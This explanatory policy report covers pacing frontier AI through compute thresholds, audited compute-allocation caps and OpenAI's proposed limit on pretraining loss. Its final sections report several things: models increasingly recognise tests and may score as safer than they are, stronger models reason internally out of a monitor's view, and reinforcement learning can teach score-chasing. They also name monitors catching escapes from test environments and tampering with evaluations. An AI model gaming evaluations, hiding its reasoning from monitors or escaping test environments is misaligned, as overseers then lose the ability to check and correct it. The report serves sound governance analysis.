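The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method, provided they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. In the chip example, a utilisation of 40% instead of 30% raises the total by a third, which is more than the 30% margin. Estimates this imprecise are tolerable for deciding which companies a regulator should look at, but would be useless for checking a promise to use 10% less compute on the next model than on the last.

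The EU's rules on timing would transfer better to a voluntary commitment. Developers book large numbers of chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant digits and describing the method. An auditor can later compare the estimate with the logs, and the developer can't choose its method after seeing the result.

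### Anthropic's models below the threshold

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responded on December 4, 2026 to OpenAI's proposal to set limits by pretraining loss. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports that Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attributes the same statement to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who added that this includes models that advanced the frontier.

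According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much weaker guide to a model than its pretraining loss. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

If Anthropic counts training compute the way California does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under SB 53, and they won't be under the RAISE Act when it takes effect. Neither law would exempt the company, because one training run above 10^26 operations, even an unfinished one, is enough to make it a frontier developer, and it easily passes the revenue test. But obligations that apply to individual frontier models would not cover most of the models Anthropic sells. Neither law would cover a developer that kept every run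 below 10^26, however capable its models or large its revenue.

How much the statement shows depends on what Anthropic counted. Both outlets describe a figure for training a model, but neither specifies whether it includes the tokens generated in reinforcement learning or the synthetic data. The invented model could truthfully appear in such a statement at 6 × 10^25 FLOP and in a regulator's file at 1.08 × 10^26. Anthropic also gave no figure for any one model, and "most" allows for exceptions. An outsider's forecast on the forum LessWrong, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, includes a guess that a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirteen times the threshold, was "probably Mythos 5". The guess and Anthropic's statement could both be right, because Mythos 5 could be an exception.

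There are still some reasons to believe Anthropic. The company has urged since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers come down to 10^25, according to 机器之心, so it is not using the disclosure to argue for lighter regulation. It had also made a similar statement before, telling the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). That cost is consistent with the claim, since $30 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour pays for 15 million H100-hours, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, but they could be much bigger and still stay below 10^26. Evaluators with access to the training logs could settle the matter for each model in a few days if someone told them which activities to count.

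### Whether the thresholds are still useful

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before the model exists. Capabilities can be tested only once there is a model, and by then the developer may already be using it internally. The European Commission adds that training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It uses compute even though it calls it "an imperfect proxy". It also considered listing the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, but decided that this wasn't feasible.

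The EU also treats the threshold as a presumption that the developer or the Commission can challenge. A developer whose model is above 10^25 can present evidence that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and can also change the threshold. California and New York have no comparable way to cover an individual model below their thresholds.

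The argument against thresholds is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps changing. If it fell to a third each year (an illustrative rate), a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027. A fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to catch. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, not for METR. Tenobrus considers pretraining loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

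Changes in training methods also make compute thresholds harder to interpret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, which grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. A threshold based on pretraining runs has no obvious meaning for a model that uses half its training compute to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Whether such a model crosses the threshold may depend more on the rule for counting compute than on what the model can do.

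These objections are much stronger against using compute as a limit than against using it as a filter. Developers can complain if a low filter catches their harmless models, but the regulator may never hear of dangerous models that a high filter misses, particularly if the developer keeps them in-house. That is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's proposed 10^25 to 10^26, although it would need lowering again if efficiency kept improving. In California the lower number would also cost small companies little, because of the revenue test.

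If Kaplan is right, a developer could promise never to exceed 10^26 FLOP in a single training run and continue at full speed. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The Commission deliberately leaves some of this compute out of a model's total. If staff learn a more efficient way to train from an exploratory project, the compute used for that project doesn't count, although it may be the reason the next model stays below the threshold. To limit such work, a commitment would have to cover all the company's chips and how it divides them.

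## Dividing compute between capability research, safety and customers

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model, but UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's smaller-scale research has continued, and that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time. If researchers find a way in December to get the same result with half the compute, the run that starts in January can use it.

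Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts how AI will develop, calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). It could cause a burst of progress once training goes ahead, and in the meantime China could steal the methods or they could spread in other ways. Lifland would therefore limit the compute a company uses for AI research of every kind, so that the methods improve more slowly too.

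Checking how a company divides its compute requires different records from checking a limit on one training run. An auditor looking for a forbidden run mostly has to find the company's largest training jobs, but must know what every large job was for to check that capability research takes no more than 15% of the company's compute.

AI developers can use the same chips for research or for serving customers. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni says in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), referring to the AI chips that Google designs. Google's researchers compete for them with paying customers and the search and cloud businesses. Andrew Dai left the company because he didn't expect to get enough compute there to improve how models understand images. A cap on capability research would cover his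 project and the work on Gemini, Google's main model, but not the chips used to answer customers' questions.

Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes compute allocation as one of three measures of the company's own work. A shared cap would also require rival developers to sort their computing jobs into the same categories.

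### What a developer would log

In November 2026, Lifland proposed verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which developers regularly report how they use their compute and outside auditors verify the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) turned the idea into a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, which an auditor then checks.

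Each entry in the log gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | What the job involved | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether the text feeds into training |
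| In-house use of models | Internal account | Model, number of tokens, transcript | Whether the text feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, number of tokens, transcript | The work it monitors |

If an engineer asks a coding agent to try ten training methods, the agent itself may use very little compute, but an auditor can follow the links in the log to the ten jobs it launched. Transcripts will have gaps, because some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their text. An auditor can see how much those customers used a model, but not what they used it for.

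The log covers the compute a company uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns. Google, for example, supplies chips to Anthropic and Meta. Suppose Google's AI lab uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours, 600,000 of them on capability research, and Google rents another 1,000,000 to other developers. Google's capability share would be 60% if it reported on the lab alone, but 30% if it counted the rented chips as serving customers, even if the renters used every hour to train better models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this problem by attributing compute to the developer that uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* applies this method to five developers, but its figures are outside estimates and do not separate safety research from capability research.

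### From GPU-hours to percentages

Before adding up chip-hours, the company converts them to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. If a chip is rated as equal to two H100s, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,000.

The ratio for converting hours on one chip into hours on another depends on which capacity the developer compares. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads data from its memory about 1.43 times as fast. Arithmetic speed matters most in pretraining, while memory speed often matters more when a model is answering customers. Suppose a developer uses 500,000 H100-hours for capability research and 500,000 H200-hours for customers. Capability research's share is 50% if the developer compares arithmetic speed and 41% if it compares memory speed. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so that readers could at least redo the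 calculation.

AI systems and staff then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capability compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any in-house use of models for these purposes. The company also estimates its idle compute, which covers spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use.

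Their example disclosure describes a company that is not slowing down. They also show the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
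| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 2% is on top of the 19%, since the shares would otherwise add up to only 98%. Capability work therefore takes 66% of compute before the change and 20% after it. The example has no separate share for in-house use of models. Dean and Larsen presumably split that compute between the two research categories, because they count some in-house use as capability work and some as safety work.

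The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, together with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capability work, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute classified this way really went to capability research, the chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project would be about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

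Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to go through a channel with penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect the chief executive and board would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

### How much time a 15% cap might buy

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very quickly. They are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

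Any such estimate depends on how large the capability share would otherwise be, how fast the company's total compute is growing, and how strongly progress depends on compute. It also assumes that the other leading developers accept the cap. Cutting the share from the example's 66% to 15% leaves the company with less than a quarter of its research compute. But if its total compute triples every year (an illustrative rate), 15% of the larger total will equal the original 66% after about 16 months. This takes about 13 months if the total quadruples every year, and 26 months if it doubles. A year is therefore a plausible order of magnitude.

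As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute is delayed less than the size of the cut suggests.

The delay could be shorter still because the developer keeps what it has already learned and would drop its least useful experiments first. It could also move compute hours to the most productive type of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training techniques turn compute into capability at different rates. But slower research would also postpone the AI systems that are supposed to speed up later research, which could lengthen the delay.

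Most of the compute that the example takes from capability work goes to customers. Their share rises by 32 percentage points, while misuse classifiers and non-capability research gain 7 each. An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that safety research could instead take compute from customers, within a limit on how much service they lose. In one version of the model, catastrophe has a 75% probability if development goes ahead at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point in both cases.

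These percentages depend on the probabilities and costs that Gan put into the model, so they are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts. They still count against the assumption that safety gains must come from slowing capability research. If a developer disclosed only how much compute went to capability research and how much went to everything else, outsiders could not tell whether it had followed Gan's policy, because that policy moves compute between safety and customers, and both would be counted under "everything else".

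### Deciding what counts as a capabilities activity

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. This should remain true even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the limit. And reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a job, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

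The simplest definition that passes all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and outsiders still have access to the models. They therefore exclude some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They would consider dropping either or both of these exclusions if they proved too difficult to apply.

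They don't expect any definition to identify exactly the work that improves capabilities. When in doubt, they would count a job as capability work, because missing one that speeds up progress would be worse than including a harmless one. They would also not worry much about activities that use very little compute. That is a sensible way to keep the log manageable, but a small experiment can still lead to a large efficiency gain. The main protection is that a company would usually have to test and use the discovery in larger jobs, which the cap would cover.

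Alignment training is probably the hardest type of work to classify, because a model that has learned to follow instructions as people intend is both safer in some respects and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, such training is capability compute, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-inclusion supports the same classification. But alignment training then has to share the capped compute with everything else, so a company under pressure could do less of it. Anthropic's 14-day rule instead exempts alignment work.

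Evaluations can later become capability work. A developer can use a set of programming problems with an automatic scorer to test a model or to train it through reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen's sample log contains a research job that runs the script "evals.py" on the dataset "rl-envs-v2". The names suggest both testing and reinforcement learning environments, so no one could classify the job from them alone. If the developer later trains on the model's attempts, the original test has generated training data, and the developer should correct its earlier disclosure. An auditor could look for such cases because research entries in the log include dataset names.

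Dean and Larsen count customer use as capability research if the developer trains on the resulting text or a paraphrase of it. Otherwise, a company could offer a free product mainly to collect training data. How much compute to count is less clear if software reads every conversation and picks the best 1% for training. The European Commission's rule for private synthetic data includes discarded samples. Under that rule, all the compute used to serve those customers would count as capability research, even though they had received useful answers. Counting only the compute used for the selected 1% and for filtering seems more reasonable.

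A safety researcher's coding agent might write software for detecting misuse, which is plainly safety work. It might also speed up a training program that the whole company uses. Classifying the agent's compute by the researcher's team would count both as safety work, making it easy to relabel capability work as safety. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and compliance teams and is moving more than 100 other employees. An auditor would need to check what these employees' agents do after the move. The agents' transcripts and a list of the jobs each one launched would help.

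A company could also use a rival's coding agents for its own capability research. The rival would then report that compute as customer use, and the company's own disclosure would omit it. Lifland notes that companies could get around limits on in-house models this way, and Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they are not using outside compute to escape the cap.

### The same logs under a 60% cap

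Suppose a developer promises to spend no more than 60% of its compute on capability research. Over one reporting period, its chips provide 1,000,000 GPU-hours, already converted to a common unit:

- 500,000 hours of work that is plainly capability research;
- 250,000 disputed hours, made up of 130,000 for alignment training, 70,000 for evaluations that the developer later used as training tasks, and 50,000 for coding agents that safety staff used;
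- 200,000 hours of serving customers;
- 50,000 idle hours.

The capability share depends on whether the disputed hours count and whether the total includes idle time:

| | Disputed hours left out | Disputed hours counted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all hours | 50% | 75% |
| Share of hours in use | 53% | 79% |

The developer has kept its promise if the disputed hours are exempt and broken it if they count, although nobody disagrees about what the chips did. If the parties decide each type of work separately, the developer keeps its promise only if no more than 100,000 of the disputed hours count. It therefore needs an exemption for alignment training and at least one of the other two types of work.

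Idle time doesn't change the outcome here, but it could in a closer case. With 580,000 hours of capability research, the share would be 58% of all hours and 61% of the hours in use. A developer could also lower its reported share of all hours by leaving old chips switched off. Basing the percentage on hours in use prevents this.

Dean and Larsen accept that their definition has many edge cases. They argue that the exact line isn't very important as long as a company can't use the excluded in-house compute for large capability gains. If the 250,000 disputed hours add nothing to capabilities, the company's pace depends only on the other 500,000 hours, whichever definition it uses. But whether the company has kept its promise still depends on the definition, and a rival that is holding back its own research in return will care about that.

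The definition can also determine whether the cap slows capability research. If the disputed hours count, the developer has to cut 150,000 hours to get from 75% to 60%. It could cut all of them from alignment training and safety evaluations and leave the 500,000 hours of plain capability research untouched. Over-inclusion would then reduce safety work without slowing capability research. This is a serious weakness in the preference for false positives, at least when the cap is loose.

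The argument is much stronger with a cap of 15%. The developer could spend no more than 150,000 hours on capability research under either definition, so even if it cut all the disputed work, it would still have to cut the plainly capability-related work by at least 70%.

But a low cap makes leaks more serious. Suppose the disputed work is exempt and a quarter of it advances capabilities as effectively as ordinary research. Those 62,500 hours would raise the actual amount of capability research to 212,500, about 42% more than the cap allows. Under the 60% cap, the same hours would add only about 10% to the permitted amount. Gan's model supports the concern about leaks, because within the fixed shares that Gan tested, a company that commits before it knows which safety methods will work loses little unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

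Two other proposals would not require classifying safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for internal research and development. In the example, the cap would cover all 750,000 research hours, and nobody would need to decide whether alignment training made the model more useful. An earlier plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, includes a minimum share of compute for outside customers. An auditor could check that share by separating external from internal use.

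Either rule would be easier to apply than a capability cap, but neither would protect safety research from cuts. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project also proposed a minimum share for transparent safety research. That minimum would again give developers a reason to describe capability work as safety work, and require auditors to decide whether alignment training counts as safety research.

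## Pretraining loss as a common measure of capability

Limits on compute restrict what a developer puts into its research. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limiting one of the results, pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting unseen text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by this measure. An auditor with the model and the test text can calculate the loss without deciding which computing jobs were safety research. But the loss depends heavily on the text, and a model can become much more capable while its loss stays the same.

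### How to calculate it

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss uses only the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

> loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and ln is the natural logarithm. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the loss, and a token it thought unlikely adds a lot. Here are two invented models on a text of four tokens:

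| Token | Weaker model's probability | Adds | Stronger model's probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Second | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Third | 25% | 1.39 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Fourth | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.15 | | 0.73 |

Perplexity is e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the loss, which gives 3.2 for the weaker model and 2.1 for the stronger one. The weaker model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens, and the stronger one as if it were choosing between two. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

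Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because better predictions let the same text be stored in fewer bits. The higher the probability the model gave a token, the fewer bits a program needs to store it. If a model's loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the same text takes up 23% less space.

A lower loss usually goes with more correct predictions, but not always. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. Suppose one model always assigns a 45% probability to the right token and 55% to a wrong one. Its first choice is never correct, and its loss is 0.80. Another model assigns the right token 99% four times out of five and 1% the fifth time. Its first choice is right 80% of the time, but its loss is higher, at 0.93, because confident mistakes add heavily to the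 loss.

### Why two developers' figures don't compare

A tokeniser is the program that cuts text into tokens, and each developer designs its own. Suppose one developer's tokeniser cuts a line of code into 20 tokens and another's cuts it into 15. Both models give the line the same probability, which corresponds to a total loss of 18. The first developer reports a loss of 0.90 per token and the second reports 1.20, although the models predict the line equally well.

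Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes this difference, since the line has 60 bytes whichever tokeniser is used. Both developers then report 0.30 per byte. Measuring loss per byte also prevents a developer from getting around a limit on capability. If the rule set a minimum loss per token, a developer could stay above it by switching to a tokeniser with longer tokens.

Loss per byte is still comparable only if developers test their models on the same text, because some text is much more predictable than other text. Suppose a model's loss is 0.4 on routine code and 1.2 on unusual algorithms. It would score 0.80 on a test set split evenly between the two, but 0.60 if routine code made up three-quarters of the set. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 separate domains of text, because a single figure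 for a mixed collection hides such differences.

Measuring every model's loss on the same text would still favour some developers. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than one trained on a broader mixture, even if the broader model is better at everything else. A model trained on the test text itself will score well because it has memorised the text. Loss also depends on how much preceding text the model is given, since a function halfway through a long file is easier to predict when the input includes the beginning of the file.

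Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI held out of training. This is a sensible way for OpenAI to track its own progress, because private code is unlikely to leak into the training data from the web, but it works poorly for comparing companies. OpenAI's models may have an advantage over a rival's because they may have been trained on other parts of the codebase, which share the same in-house libraries and naming habits. OpenAI is also unlikely to give its code to a competitor for the test.

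### OpenAI's figures and Pachocki's case

Pachocki gives several loss values and describes what the models with those losses could do. The right-hand column shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the correct token, calculated from its loss on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Loss | Model | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
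|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in text | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model OpenAI used for mathematics | A run of solutions to open problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None named | Further capabilities, which he can't predict | About 50% |

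These small differences in loss accompany very large differences in ability. Pachocki, who credits pretraining with most of what a model can do, sees this as a reason to track loss closely. Benchmarks, by contrast, become less useful as models improve. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly too easy by the time of GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give those early models today's tests.

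His other argument concerns AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before they began to solve one after another, at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen to pretraining research as soon as 2027, and doubts work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. Sudden progress in pretraining would show up in the loss whether people or AI systems had made the discoveries, so a limit based on loss wouldn't require anyone to measure how far a company had automated its research.

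Pachocki therefore proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that would hold until developers reached a set milestone in monitoring their models. PYMNTS reports that he did not name a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no other developer that had agreed to the idea.

The link between particular loss values and particular abilities is the weakest part of the case. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, makes the same point as a criticism. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 extends a pattern that people noticed after the abilities had appeared. Something important may well happen in that window, but a limit of 0.70 would be a precaution against unknown abilities, and a developer that wanted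 to cross it could fairly ask what the danger was.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of this measure, including that developers are hard to compare, which he thinks they can overcome if they are open with each other. He adds in a footnote that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. Another weakness is that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about.

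He also concedes that loss misses progress outside pretraining, above all the long written reasoning that models produce before they answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on frontier AI relied too heavily on the scale of pretraining. OpenAI's figures partly support that warning. According to thezvi, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models improved enormously. But Caputo also thought that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", and OpenAI's figures for 2026 are evidence against that.

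The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A programmer can name a variable "count" or "total", and no model, however intelligent, can always predict which. Suppose this uncertainty keeps loss on OpenAI's code from falling below 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would then close about a fifth of the gap to that floor, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of what remained. Pachocki expects ever smaller falls in loss to bring ever larger gains in intelligence. A promise to lower loss by no more than 0.05 a year would therefore become less restrictive in later years, when restraint would matter most.

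### The break in February 2026

Two days after the post, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had included. From 2022 until February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

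Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute that paid off in 2026, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models. If he is right, the fast fall in loss may come from ordinary work paying off all at once, and it could slow when OpenAI has used up those gains. If AI systems are causing a growing share of the fall, each new model could speed up the next. The two explanations call for different limits. A cap on compute would slow a fall that came mostly from larger training runs, but would do less to slow one that came from better methods.

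A simpler possibility is that OpenAI changed its priorities. thezvi interprets the figures to mean that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A change in priorities would explain both the flat stretch and the break, and it is compatible with Pachocki's account.

Some of the acceleration might not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that OpenAI's method of measurement produced the shape of the graph. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and passes on a more specific concern. OpenAI used one tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards, and its figures may not correct for the change. If the newer tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens for the same code (an illustrative figure), it would raise the loss per token by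 about 5% and hide some of the progress before 2026. Correcting for this would cut the acceleration from a factor of seven to about four. The break would remain, because the tokeniser changed in 2024.

The age of the test code could also matter. If the snapshot is recent, the newest models may have trained on public code that uses the same libraries and conventions, while GPT-3.5 could not have. Their loss would then be lower partly because their training data is more recent.

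OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small, as thezvi notes, but this is probably a lesser problem. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the text had 10,000 independent tokens, the average would have a standard error of 0.02. That is nearly a year of progress at the old rate, but only about an eighth of a year's progress at the new one. Much of this error would also cancel when comparing the models, because they were all tested on the same text. A more serious worry is that the steep line depends on the few models, out of 13, that came out after February.

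OpenAI could answer most of these questions with data it probably already has. Loss per byte would remove the doubt about tokenisers, and results on a second collection of text, such as general prose, would show whether the break is specific to OpenAI's code. The end date of each pretraining run would also help, because a company that starts releasing its models sooner after training will appear to progress faster on a graph of release dates. To separate the effect of the backlog from that of automation, outsiders would need to know how much compute each run used and which improvements came from AI.

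Measures of what finished models can do don't show the same break. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen at a constant 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. The index therefore reflected the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, but shows nothing unusual in 2026, when the loss began to fall sharply.

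METR offered a possible reason on December 5, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from long thinking can match one with better pretraining that gains less. If so, the two kinds of progress could partly replace each other, and the index would rise steadily while the source of the gains changed.

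### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in his reply of December 4. Anthropic had been more guarded a month earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, strongly suspected that the missing evidence included loss figures, although he had no inside information.

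Kaplan shows the two companies' models on separate charts, and loss falls over time on both. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The main one is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

The evidence for this comes from setting loss beside Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The statistical consultant who wrote *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses Epoch's method and adds results from its internal benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

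| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rises by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss falls by 0.002. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

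Anthropic has an interest in this argument and calculated the scores, so an outside check is useful. Epoch's public index puts o1 at about 142.7 and o3 at about 147.1, with 90% confidence intervals that don't overlap. The public scores and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable, according to a profile titled *Epoch AI*, but o3 is clearly ahead of o1 in both.

Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only drew out abilities that pretraining had already created. The nearly identical losses do suggest that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, or on a closely related one. But this answer doesn't help an outsider judge what a model can do now. It implies that a model may have a lot of latent ability that its loss doesn't reveal, and that a developer could draw out this ability without exceeding a limit on loss.

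Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure if it becomes a limit. IT之家 reports that he cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Developers normally try to minimize loss, but a company near a limit would want its loss to look high. It could leave code out of pretraining and teach it to the model in a later stage, or test a copy saved before the last part of pretraining, when loss usually falls considerably. Pachocki has doubts about separating the stages, but he thinks developers can still distinguish creating a model's abilities from drawing them out later.

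Finally, a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that flawed scoring in that stage can teach a model to chase scores or pursue aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's automated tests offer weak evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. The misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, as the pretrained models get larger. But the four models presumably differ in more than size, and Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognising tests, which could lower the score without making them safer.

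The opposite concern is at least as serious. Pachocki expects that as loss falls, models will more often notice that they are being tested, and today's main alignment checks will work less well. Kaplan agrees in part, because a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains when told to. But he thinks developers can still catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen their monitors in step with their models. If monitoring falls behind anyway, a limit on loss would address the cause more directly than one based on a benchmark.

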